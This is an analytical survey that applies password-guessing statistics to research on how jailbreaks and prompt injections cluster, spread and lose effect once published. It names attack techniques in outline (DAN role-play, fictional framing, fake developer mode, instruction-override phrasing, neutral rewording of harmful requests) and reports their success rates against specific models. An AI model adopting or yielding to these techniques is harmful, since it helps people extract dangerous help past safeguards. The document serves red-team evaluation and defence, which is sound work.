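Blocki and Liu consider a perfect-knowledge attacker instead of choosing a particular cracker. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a designer should assume the attacker will eventually know everything about the system. The guessing curve λ_*G* describes this attacker's success. Nobody knows the true distribution of passwords, but a large sample is enough to prove that λ_*G* lies between two limits, whatever the shape of the distribution.

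The lower limit comes from a simple experiment:

1. Split the sample of *N* passwords at random into a large part and a small test part of *d* passwords.
2. Rank the passwords in the large part by how often they occur, and put the top *G* in a dictionary.
3. Count how many passwords in the test part are in the dictionary. Call this number *h*.
4. Subtract a margin *t* for luck and divide by *d*.

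The result is a lower bound:

λ_*G* ≥ (*h* − *t*)/*d*, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*t*²/*d*).

The test passwords played no part in building the dictionary, so they act as fresh draws. On average, a dictionary built from a sample can't guess more of them than an attacker who knows the true top *G* passwords. The share the dictionary guesses, minus an allowance *t* for luck, is therefore a lower bound on the share that attacker would guess. Blocki and Liu used test sets of 25,000 passwords and wanted 99% confidence, which makes *t* about 240 passwords. If a dictionary contained 10,000 of the 25,000, for example, the bound would be 9,760/25,000, or 39%, compared with the 40% the dictionary guessed.

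This bound also describes a realistic attack, since a criminal with a partial leak could build the same dictionary and use it on the remaining accounts.

The bound stops rising once the dictionary contains every distinct password in the large part, because further guesses have nothing to draw on. It levels off at about

1 − Unique(*S*)/*N*,

where Unique(*S*) is the number of passwords that appear exactly once in the sample *S*. To see why, take one password out of the sample and check whether the rest still contains it. The check fails only if that password appeared once. Repeating this for every password gives a failure rate of Unique(*S*)/*N*, which is a good estimate of the chance that the next user's password will be one the sample has never shown. That chance is called the unseen mass, and the estimate goes by the name Good–Turing.

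In the RockYou list, 11.9 million of the 32.6 million passwords appear only once, so the bound levels off at about 63.5%. For 000webhost, a web-hosting company whose breach exposed 15.3 million passwords, 59% appear only once and the bound levels off at 41%. The other 59% of users may still be vulnerable, because we can't tell from the sample which guesses would open their accounts.

### The opposite error

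Blocki and Liu use the raw sample to set an upper limit on the perfect-knowledge attacker's success rate. They rank all its passwords by frequency and add up the share of users covered by the top *G*. No attacker limited to *G* guesses could open more of the accounts in the sample, because these are its most common passwords. The attacker's true success rate is therefore no higher than this share plus a small allowance for luck (about 0.04 percentage points for RockYou).

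The raw sample gives an excellent estimate of λ_*G* when *G* is small but a badly wrong one when *G* is large. Once *G* reaches the number of distinct passwords in the sample, the guesses cover everyone in it and the estimate is 100%, however good the passwords are. Blocki and Liu give an extreme example. Suppose 2^33 people, more than the world's population, each had a random 56-bit password. The estimate from the raw sample would be that 2^33 guesses open every account, but they would actually open about one in 8 million.

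The same breached list can therefore make other people's passwords look stronger than they are, because it lacks any password its own users didn't choose. It also makes its own users' passwords look weaker than they are when testers try a large number of guesses from it.

Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a set of constraints, narrows the range for large *G*. The program starts with every possible password distribution, described by how many passwords there are at each level of probability. It excludes those that would be very unlikely to produce the observed numbers of passwords that appear once, twice and so on up to five times, then finds the lowest and highest λ_*G* among the rest. The true distribution is almost certainly among those that remain, so the true λ_*G* almost certainly lies between these two values.

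Repeated passwords in a sample give information about passwords outside it. If nearly all the passwords that appear once had only one user in the world, few others of similar rarity would appear twice. When many do appear twice, that suggests a good number of the passwords seen once, and of those not seen at all, have several users each and are worth guessing.

The results for the 69.3 million Yahoo! passwords show that neither method is best everywhere:

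| Guesses per account | Split sample (lower) and raw sample (upper) | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 34.14–35.55% | 3.58–45.66% |
| 67.1 million | 56.41–100% | 61.76–77.72% |

At the smaller number of guesses, counting alone gives the answer to within 1.5 percentage points, and the linear programs add nothing. At the larger number, the raw sample gives only a useless upper bound of 100%, while the linear programs show that at least 22% of users' passwords would survive even a perfect-knowledge attacker. For RockYou at 1.3 × 10^8 guesses, the split sample gives a lower bound of 62.64% on the share cracked, just under the most that method can give, and the linear program raises this to 72.70%. The best lower bound from earlier work was 53.95%.

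### How far the crackers fall short

Blocki and Liu used these limits to check how close existing crackers come to the best possible attack. They took published results for Markov models, grammars, a neural network, John the Ripper and Hashcat. At about 8.4 million guesses per account, none of these broke more than 14% of the 000webhost passwords, while a perfect-knowledge attacker would break at least 39.16%. On a list from the adult site Brazzers, the best model broke 42.14% with 2.1 million guesses, and a perfect-knowledge attacker would break at least 58.05%. Whichever of these crackers a tester chose, at least a quarter of the 000webhost users had passwords that would survive it but fall to a perfect-knowledge attacker with the same number of guesses.

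An attacker can benefit from knowing only part of the true distribution. No real attacker knows all of it, so the comparison is arguably unfair to the crackers, and part of the gap surely comes from local knowledge, because the bound for 000webhost rests on 15 million of the site's own passwords. But when Blocki and Liu's simulated attackers guessed Neopets passwords from a leaked part of the list, they soon overtook the minimum-guess-number heuristic as that part grew. The heuristic combined all five kinds of cracker and had matched KoreLogic well in the earlier study, yet it underestimated an attacker who had more of the right data.

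The objection is weaker still for small numbers of guesses. An online attacker with 100 tries needs to know only the 100 most popular passwords, which are the easiest to learn from any leak. Blocki and Liu also argue that advice based on the perfect-knowledge attacker lasts longer, because an organisation doesn't have to revisit its policy whenever someone publishes a better cracker.

Crackers are still useful for guessing passwords that are not in the sample. Blocki and Liu built a hybrid attacker that first tries every password in the large part of the sample and then uses a cracking model to generate more. For Brazzers, a hybrid with a neural network gave a lower bound of 96.34% on the share of accounts that 10^16 guesses would open, while the best bound without a cracker was 58.62%. Any cracker's success is valid evidence about the perfect-knowledge attacker, who can always do at least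 as well, but a cracker's failure does not show that this attacker would also fail. *Confident Monte Carlo*, by Liu, Blocki and Bai, gives rigorous guessing curves for particular probabilistic models, but these show only how well one known cracker performs.

The bounds require a lot of data. When Blocki and Liu cut the Yahoo! sample to 10,000 passwords, the upper and lower bounds moved apart rapidly as the number of guesses grew. All the sets that KoreLogic attacked were smaller than that, so for studies of that size, running several crackers may still be the best available method. The bounds also describe a whole population of passwords, so they can't be used to judge whether a particular password is strong. Any tool that claims to do so is only reporting how certain crackers would fare against that password.

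### Independent draws from one distribution

All these guarantees assume that the passwords in the sample are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. If one person opens several accounts with the same password, the draws are not independent, and the copies make that password look more popular than it is.

The linear program can detect bad cases because sometimes no distribution fits the data. It found none for a LinkedIn list of 177.5 million passwords, which came with only 164.6 million distinct email addresses, so many entries were probably duplicates. Blocki and Liu rejected that list. The program found a possible distribution for each of the eight lists they kept, which is some evidence of independence but not proof, because milder duplication could go undetected.

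The sample also has to come from the same distribution as the passwords the defender wants to protect. At Yahoo!, for example, eight guesses per account would open between 1.65% and 1.88% of accounts with passwords chosen under a six-character minimum, against 1.39% to 1.61% of the rest, although the rule helped against attackers with between 256 and about 524,000 guesses. A bound computed from the older passwords would have been slightly too optimistic about the newer ones. The risk is greater when an organisation relies on another site's breached list, because its own users may speak another language, face other rules or value their accounts more. Blocki and Liu recommend sampling one's own users where possible. Their method needs only the kind of counts that Bonneau collected at Yahoo! without seeing a password.

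Red-teamers share tips and build on each other's successes, so their attempts fit this assumption much less well than passwords do. Anyone applying these estimators to red-teaming would have to justify the assumption separately.

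## Whether human-written jailbreaks cluster on common techniques

Whether jailbreaks cluster depends on whether one compares their wording or their technique. Repeats in a breached password list are easy to count because two passwords match only if they are the same string. Jailbreaks have no such natural unit, since one technique can be worded in many ways and a lightly edited prompt is essentially the same attack.

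Exact repetition matters for passwords because a guess opens an account only if every character is right. A jailbreak doesn't have to match a fixed string, and an attacker can easily reword it, so a developer who blocks a thousand exact prompts gains little if the idea behind them still works. The comparison with passwords therefore holds only if jailbreaks cluster by technique, so that most new ones rely on ideas testers already know. Repeated wording still affects how much a test set covers, since 50 prompts in 20 versions each are closer to a test of 50 attacks than of 1,000.

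Technique is also the harder of the two to measure, because software compares texts, and the text of a jailbreak mostly reflects its subject. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts that combined 50 harmful requests with various jailbreak strategies, then scored how similar the prompts were, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs that shared both request and strategy averaged 0.72, pairs that shared only the request averaged 0.65, and pairs that shared only the strategy averaged 0.35. A program that sorts a mixed collection by similarity will therefore sort it mostly by request and only slightly by strategy.

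### Whose jailbreaks the collections contain

Shen and colleagues chose the Reddit communities and Discord servers for their collection by searching for "ChatGPT", then added three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They relied largely on users' own tags to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. One website, FlowGPT, supplied 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. The resulting sample is of hobbyists from 2022 and 2023 who wanted others to see their work, and it poorly represents people who wanted to keep theirs private. On Discord, some users asked others not to spread their prompts, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

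Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for over 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If none of those prompts overlapped, those 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the collection.

To find near-copies, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of prompts, linked similar pairs, and used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. It found 131 groups, 91% of which contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups came from two accounts on average and lasted 42 days. The larger groups reached an average of seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. This mix of a few widely copied families and many obscure ones roughly resembles the distribution of passwords in a password list.

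Wording is a poor guide to technique, though. Prompts in the earliest of the large families tell ChatGPT to become DAN ("do anything now"), a character free of all rules. Those in another ask for two characters, one well-behaved and one who always contradicts the first, and those in a third place the request inside a fictional world. Edit distance puts these in separate groups, although all three ask the model to pretend. Within one family, prompts also combine several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and claiming that a special developer mode is on. So the number of techniques could be higher or lower than 131.

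*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) studied a different population, users of public chatbots whose conversations researchers had logged. The team took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the rest, proposing new tactics where none of the existing ones fitted. It produced 105,438 labels, about six per prompt, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics.

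Each tactic appeared 18 or 19 times on average, which suggests a good deal of reuse. But the prompts came from two separate logs, one with 2,526 distinct tactics and the other with 3,903. If the clustering treated both logs alike, they shared only about 740 tactics. If users had been drawing on a small shared stock of ideas, the second log should have added far fewer new tactics. Some of the variety is probably an artefact, because GPT-4 was free to coin new names and the clustering may have left one idea under several of them.

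Jiang and colleagues also concluded that chatbot users use a wider range of tactics than public collections contain, because they found only 510 tactics in 666 prompts from the collection by Shen's team. But their sample of users' prompts was 25 times larger, and larger samples nearly always contain more distinct tactics. Dividing by the number of prompts reverses the result (0.77 tactics per prompt in the public collection against 0.34 in the users' prompts), but this is also unfair, because new tactics become rarer as a sample grows. A fair comparison would require samples of the same size.

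The largest collection is JailbreakDB, which Hong, Wu and colleagues assembled from 48 sources for *SoK* (2025). Its 445,752 entries come from datasets released with research on attacks and defences, so they are a sample of what researchers have used. Some entries are harmful requests with no jailbreak, and a separate column marks these. Others were generated by automated attack programs. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across the sources so that the big ones don't dominate a test.

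Test sets can also be large because they repeat a few templates. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject* that BIPIA, a well-known set of about 35,000 prompt injections, contains only 50 underlying attack templates. A high block rate on such a set mostly shows how a system handles those 50 templates.

### What contestants wrote

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a contest to collect more varied attacks. The 839 participants hid instructions in emails to try to make an AI email assistant send a particular message to a particular address. This is prompt injection with a harmless goal, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but the attacks came from people who knew which defences they faced and could win money.

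The contest's participants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. More than half of the submissions were exact repeats, partly because they tried the same email against several of the contest's 64 combinations of task, model and defence.

The organisers then sorted the distinct prompts into 500 clusters by the words they contained. Each of the 20 largest clusters held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of the total. The organisers interpret this as showing that even the most common attack strategies make up a small fraction of the data.

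That doesn't follow, because the clustering used K-means, which produces however many clusters the user requests. With 500 clusters, the average one has to hold 0.2% of the prompts, and with ten, at least one would have to hold 10% or more. The 20 largest clusters are between two and seven times the average size, and together they contain between 10% and 29% of all prompts. The clusters also group prompts by similar vocabulary, so a single strategy in different words could be spread over dozens of them.

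A second method, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, gives better evidence of variety. It found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts, or 45%, outside all of them because they were too unlike the others. Some of those may not be attacks. Participants sometimes submitted harmless text to see how a defence would react, and an automated labeller classified 9,452 prompts from the first phase as containing no injection and another 23,911 as uncertain.

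Some of the variety came from the contest's rules. In the second phase, a blocklist rejected first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new wording.

GPT-5.4 read the contest's successful second-phase attacks in batches of ten and condensed them into 12 families of technique, such as impersonating someone in authority or forging a summary. The organisers didn't check these families by hand or assign the 208,095 prompts to them, so the share of attacks in each family is unknown.

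### Rebuilding later attacks from earlier ones

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests technique clustering more directly, by checking whether later attacks contain anything that earlier ones lacked. It examines 32 papers that introduced attacks over a two-year period. The hypothesis is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from older ones. A skill is a component of a technique, such as presenting a request as academic work, which two separately published attack methods both do.

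The test, as the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* describes it, went as follows:

1. An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbroken versions and named the skills involved, 16,901 in all.
2. The team divided the attacks by date, with a cutoff of 15 August 2024.
3. They compressed the skills from before the cutoff into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 basic skills, called primitives.
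4. They tried to rebuild each skill from the later attacks as a combination of a few of those primitives.

The method belongs to a family called sparse dictionary learning. It represents each item as a list of numbers, *x*, and approximates it by a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

*x* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₃₉₇*d*₃₉₇,

where almost all the weights *w* are zero. If a few entries are enough to come close to *x*, the item contains little that the dictionary doesn't already cover.

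On average, each later skill needed only about five to seven primitives. As the team added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, a score for how well the dictionary explained later attacks rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The team interpreted the plateau as a sign that attacks were becoming less novel.

Dabas and colleagues then used the dictionary to train models, which is a tougher test of their hypothesis. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites harmful requests using combinations of primitives, such as a request for working code together with a story about the user's authority. The model learns to refuse many such combinations, most of which need not have appeared in a published attack, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches it to refuse particular attacks.

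On two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, this training reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, without making the models refuse many more harmless requests. It shouldn't have helped much against later jailbreaks if they had little in common with earlier ones. Covering more skills mattered, and adding more training data wasn't a substitute. Training on deeper combinations of skills also mattered, because defences trained only on single-skill prompts did poorly against more complex attacks.

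### A word list of techniques

The 397 primitives are a little like a cracker's word list, and combining them is like applying mangling rules or a password grammar. Just as a grammar can produce passwords that were in no leak, ASCoT can prepare a model for attacks that nobody has published. Abdelnabi and colleagues did something similar from the attacker's side by having GPT-5.4 write 500 new prompt injections based on their 12 families, without letting it revise the ones that failed. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini, but only ten worked against the stronger GPT-5.2.

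But rebuilding an attack after the fact is much easier than predicting it. The 95 characters on a standard keyboard can spell any password typed on it, but knowing them doesn't help anyone guess one. A password grammar helps because it also ranks the combinations by likelihood. The jailbreak dictionary shows that a later skill resembles a mixture of known ones once someone has found that skill, but it doesn't rank the untried mixtures. Five primitives can be chosen from 397 in about 80 billion ways, and an attack can use several skills. An enormous number of attacks could therefore contain "nothing fundamentally new" and still be ones that no tester has seen.

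If five to seven of the same 397 entries could match ordinary tricks of persuasion from advertising or fiction equally closely, the reconstruction would be better evidence that the dictionary is flexible than that jailbreaks share techniques. The plateau may mean that new attacks had little left to add, or that the method had reached the limit of how well any combination of short descriptions can match another description. An average score can also hide a rare attack that resembles no earlier one, and such attacks matter most for worst-case robustness.

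The extraction step could exaggerate the overlap, because a language model that names skills will tend to use familiar categories and may give an unfamiliar trick the name of the nearest familiar one. The thousands of tactics GPT-4 listed in the study by Jiang's team show that the opposite mistake, giving one trick several names, is also possible.

The choice of material probably matters more. All 32 sources are research papers, and researchers read one another's work, favour methods they can automate, and publish attacks that work on standard benchmarks. One would therefore expect strong overlap in that literature even if attackers elsewhere were far more inventive. The gains from ASCoT are evidence only that published research attacks resemble earlier ones.

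### A few common strategies and a long tail

Song and colleagues used the same 397-entry dictionary to label attacks on newer models. They trained a language model to jailbreak other models over several messages, rewarding it for succeeding and for varying its approach. They then tried it on 159 harmful requests, ten times each, against models including GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each message in a successful conversation, a program picked the 20 closest dictionary entries. GPT-4o-mini then decided which of them applied and had to quote the passage it relied on.

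On each of the three models, the ten most common strategies made up between 47% and 55% of all uses, though they are only 2.5% of the dictionary. Uses are therefore heavily clustered, but about half are spread across the remaining strategies.

The leading strategies differed between models. Fictional framing worked best against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions worked best against both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Openly stating an illicit aim worked more often on Gemini than on Claude. A tester who tried only the top ten strategies against one model on another could miss some of the second model's main weaknesses.

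These percentages count uses of a strategy, and one conversation can contain several. Blocking the ten most common strategies might stop well over half of the attacks if each attack depended on at least one of them, or far fewer if attackers could succeed without them.

The study is weak evidence for or against clustering in human-written jailbreaks. A program wrote the attacks, and its reward for variety should have spread them more evenly than if it had been free to repeat itself. But every label had to come from the existing list of 397 strategies, so the labels could not identify a new one.

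### Why attackers would end up with the same ideas

Jailbreakers can save their prompts in a file, so if those prompts cluster on common techniques, it must be for reasons other than the need to remember them.

Copying is an obvious reason for jailbreaks to cluster. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A few "superusers" kept repositories and Twitter accounts that others used as a reference, including the companies whose models were under attack. The paper also describes a user study with 92 participants in which adapting existing prompts was one of the three main ways people tried to jailbreak a model. Prompt-sharing websites work like tutorials, and from September 2023 they supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen's team collected.

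Selection adds to the effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share prompts that work and write variants of them, while prompts that don't catch on usually disappear soon. A collection then contains many variants of a few successful prompts and hardly any of the failures.

Contest rules can make techniques cluster more or less. The email contest awarded points for solving a level early and for the level's difficulty, and teams often reused a strategy from one level on others. The scoring did not reward novelty for its own sake. In HackAPrompt, an earlier contest, the goal was nearly always to make the model print one fixed sentence. Inie and colleagues ask whether this shaped participants' strategies.

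Rewarding success is enough to narrow the range of attacks an automated attacker uses, even without people copying each other. When Song and colleagues removed the reward for varied content from their attacker and retrained it, the diversity of its prompts fell from 0.26 to 0.18 on their scale. It still succeeded on 93.3% of a small set of 30 requests within five tries, the same rate as before. Other approaches worked just as well, but training no longer rewarded the attacker for finding them.

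Finally, independent attackers may converge on the same techniques because the safeguards have the same gaps. The same attacker succeeded with different strategies against GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, which fits this explanation.

If people cluster because they copy, testers who work alone or earn a bonus for novelty should find new techniques quickly, but if they cluster because a gap is open, they will keep finding the same one until somebody closes it. The email contest provides a hint of what happens when people can no longer copy. After the blocklist was introduced, a text classifier from the first phase caught 43% of the attacks that triggered the assistant's email tool, down from 60%. A detector that examines the model's internal activity instead of the text caught 90%, up from 76%. We would expect this if contestants had changed their wording more than their technique, although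 the models and other defences also changed between the phases.

### How well each kind of clustering is supported

Estimates of how many techniques exist differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Study | Material | Who or what did the grouping | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Strategies from earlier work, used in training | Researchers' fixed list | 7 |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Successful second-phase contest attacks | GPT-5.4 | 12 |
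| Inie and colleagues | 28 interviews | Researchers | 35 techniques in 12 strategies |
| Dabas and colleagues | 32 research papers | Automated pipeline | About 397 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 16,854 chatbot users' prompts | GPT-4 and clustering | 5,688 |

Most of that spread comes from how finely each team divided the material. Role-play, for example, can be counted as one technique or two hundred. Counting techniques therefore can't settle whether jailbreaks draw on a limited number of them. A better test is to fix the level of detail and measure how often new techniques appear.

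At a coarse level, new techniques seem to appear rarely. Inie and colleagues stopped at 28 interviews because the later ones added little to their categories. But they found interviewees partly by asking each one to suggest others, so they may have reached the limits of one social circle. The plateau and the training gains that Dabas's team reported suggest the same for research papers. At a fine level, however, a second set of chat logs more than doubled the number of tactics, and nearly half of the contest prompts resembled no cluster.

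How much jailbreak prompts repeat exact wording depends on the source, and is weak evidence of whether they share techniques. Repetition is extreme in test sets built from templates, and strong in raw contest logs, where people resubmit the same text. After exact repeats are removed, the contest prompts vary a great deal, while the hobbyists' prompts consist of a few heavily copied families and many small ones.

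Technique clustering is well supported for published research attacks and plausible for hobbyists, but nobody has measured a guessing curve for it. The closest finding is that ten strategies made up about half of all uses by a machine. The human samples come from people who posted their prompts, entered a contest, agreed to an interview or typed into a chatbot that kept logs. These samples probably miss attackers who have money and a reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

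## What happens to an attack after it is published

Once somebody posts a jailbreak online, the developer can find it as easily as attackers can. Attackers copy it, the developer may block it or train the model to refuse it, and researchers add it to test sets. Its success rate then usually falls, either because the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or because the model has only learned to recognise that particular attack.

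### Spreading and blocking

Popular jailbreaks seem to come in waves. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) estimates how often people used each prompt on Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks, and finds that one prompt after another came to dominate. The researchers had only vote data, so they simulated the users, and the size of the waves depends partly on their assumptions.

What the developer does next is easier to measure. Shen and colleagues tried jailbreaks from their collection on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The figures are the share of answers that complied with a forbidden question:

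| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Widely copied jailbreaks: average | Widely copied: best prompt | Less common jailbreaks: average | Less common: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November model answered as many questions as before when nobody used a jailbreak (many were fairly mild, such as requests for legal opinions). Adding a typical jailbreak now made it answer fewer. When the team attached the failed jailbreaks to the question "what is the result of 1 + 1", the model refused that too. The team suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard against the jailbreaks.

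Rewording the prompts partly got around the block. The team changed them automatically, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, and the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Beating the original took fewer than ten rewordings on average. However, the average reworded jailbreak did slightly worse than no jailbreak, so the block lastingly weakened most of the prompts, though not the best one.

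Attacks generated anew for each version of a model have stayed more effective than fixed prompts. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared hand-written jailbreaks with a program that generated new ones, using versions of GPT-3.5 from the same three months. The hand-written jailbreaks became less effective with the updates, while the program's success rate stayed above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes fortnightly tests in which every attack except PAIR became less effective on GPT-3.5 after an update in February 2024. PAIR uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. Results on GPT-4 were steadier, so attacks don't weaken at the same rate on every model.

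0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports the same decline in a more recent count, in which 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing ended. 0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known attacks, calls the decline real progress in hardening. That may be right, but the count would also fall if Anthropic had simply learned to recognise the attacks in such catalogues.

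### Blocking a password and blocking a prompt

Websites use breached lists defensively in much the same way. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's current digital identity guidelines, requires services to compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, and to make the user choose another if it is on the list. Many organisations do this with Have I Been Pwned's free password-checking service, which launched with 306 million breached passwords.

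Services check only whole passwords against the list, so near variants of listed passwords still pass. NIST therefore also requires services to help users pick a strong password, partly to discourage trivial changes after a rejection.

How much a blocklist helps depends on what the rejected users choose instead. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 1% of users want "123456" and the service blocks it. If those users spread out across thousands of other passwords, the attacker loses nearly all the benefit of that guess. If half of them choose "1234567", that password gains 0.5% of all users, and an attacker who expects this loses only about half of the benefit.

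NIST doesn't expect a password blocklist to catch everything, and it advises against very large ones. Services must also limit failed logins, so the list only has to cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit. The blocklist removes the guesses most likely to succeed, and the limit stops the attacker from making many of the others.

A list of blocked prompts gives much weaker protection than a list of breached passwords. Developers can ban accounts, but an attacker can open new ones or test prompts on another model. A jailbreaker whose prompt is blocked also looks for the smallest change that works, whereas someone whose password is rejected wants to finish signing up and may choose a very different one. Looser matching would catch more variants, but it would also reject good passwords and harmless prompts, as GPT-3.5 did with "1 + 1".

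### Training a model to refuse known attacks

A developer can instead train the model on known attacks and hope that the training generalizes to new ones. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* on what should have been an easy case. They tried only to stop a model from helping anyone make a bomb, and counted an answer as a failure only if it gave enough practical detail to build a lethal device.

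They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers many kinds of harm. They made three versions, in which attacks formed 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data, and then attacked each version in four ways:

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training (11%, 15% and 16% versions) |
|---|---|---|
| 321 existing jailbreaks | 4.36% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
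| PAIR | 0.38% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Hand-written request that treats the subject as a policy issue | 100% | 10%, 50%, 60% |
| Automated search for a string of characters to add to the prompt | 100% | 97%, 51%, 0% |

The training stopped attacks that resembled its examples but did much less against others. Wang and colleagues were not surprised by PAIR's scores of zero, because PAIR writes prompts much like those in the training data. An attack can therefore be new, and even adapt to its target, without testing the model on anything its training didn't cover.

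Each figure for the hand-written request comes from only ten answers, so the apparent rise from 10% to 60% may be partly chance. The 0% in the last row leaves out a borderline answer, and a better-tuned search might have succeeded. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be noise. More attack data also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

This result comes from one old model trained in one way. Dabas and colleagues instead trained on combinations of skills, which carried over better to attacks the model had not seen. How well a defence generalises therefore depends on what the developer teaches the model to recognise.

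### Requests that are easy to recognise

Many safety benchmarks contain harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that these requests are so blunt that models may be reacting to their vocabulary. Phrases such as "without getting caught" recur often, although few real criminals would state their aims so openly.

The requests also repeat one another. AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets, has 520 requests, and more than 45% are nearly identical to another entry. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter kept 207 AdvBench requests after removing near-copies.

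They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language while keeping its purpose and details. The average attack success rate across ten models, counted per request, rose sharply:

| Benchmark | Original requests | First rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter had not used StrongREJECT when designing the method, so the effect isn't peculiar to the two sets they had studied.

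They conclude that the models were refusing because of the trigger words. But the rewriting that removed those words also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world, and fictional framing is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. The results in the table combine both changes, so they don't show how much the vocabulary mattered by itself. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and had to decide whether advice set in a fictional world would work in the real one, which is harder than recognizing a refusal.

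The safest conclusion is that a low score on plain requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to disguised ones. Because the method worked on models from many companies, Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private tests and safety training rely on the same cues. That is possible, but a good fictional jailbreak might work on all of those models for other reasons.

### Old attacks that still work

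Public jailbreaks lose their value as a test only if developers respond to them, and some developers don't. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new one in 100% of cases, with about 15 minutes of effort.

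Two further attacks, which took the researchers about 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The old public prompt did at least as well as these new attacks, so a tester who had dismissed it as outdated would have missed the easiest attack. DeepSeek also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the jailbreak will keep working on them.

Published techniques can also work in new combinations. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* reports that two attacks used together broke xAI's new model in July 2025. At least one of the attacks was public before the launch.

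Even a carefully built defence can fail against an old prompt. Wang and colleagues also wrote a classifier that reads the whole conversation and blocks it if it is dangerous. Volunteers found six viable attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve the classifier. Thousands of automated attempts with PAIR produced no confirmed failure among the suspicious answers the team checked. Yet one of the 321 existing jailbreaks beat the classifier consistently.

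Running an old collection is therefore worthwhile, but a failure is much more informative than a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of models have strong safeguards, a third have weak safeguards patched against known attacks, and a third have weak safeguards with no patches. Suppose these groups pass a public collection 99%, 90% and 5% of the time respectively. Among the models that pass, 51% are strong, 46% are weak but patched, and under 3% are weak and unpatched. The test screens out nearly all the unpatched models, but it barely helps to distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones that have been patched.

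### What the collections leave out

A breached password list is an involuntary sample, because its users never agreed to publish their passwords. People who find jailbreaks, however, can choose whether to share them and often have good reasons not to.

Some people who find jailbreaks report them to the developer under a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants may not publish what they find without the company's consent, and Anthropic applies this rule even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 does let people publish after agreeing on the timing. Government testers also work privately. Davies, who leads red-teaming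 at the UK AI Security Institute, says the team has spent two years testing universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers.

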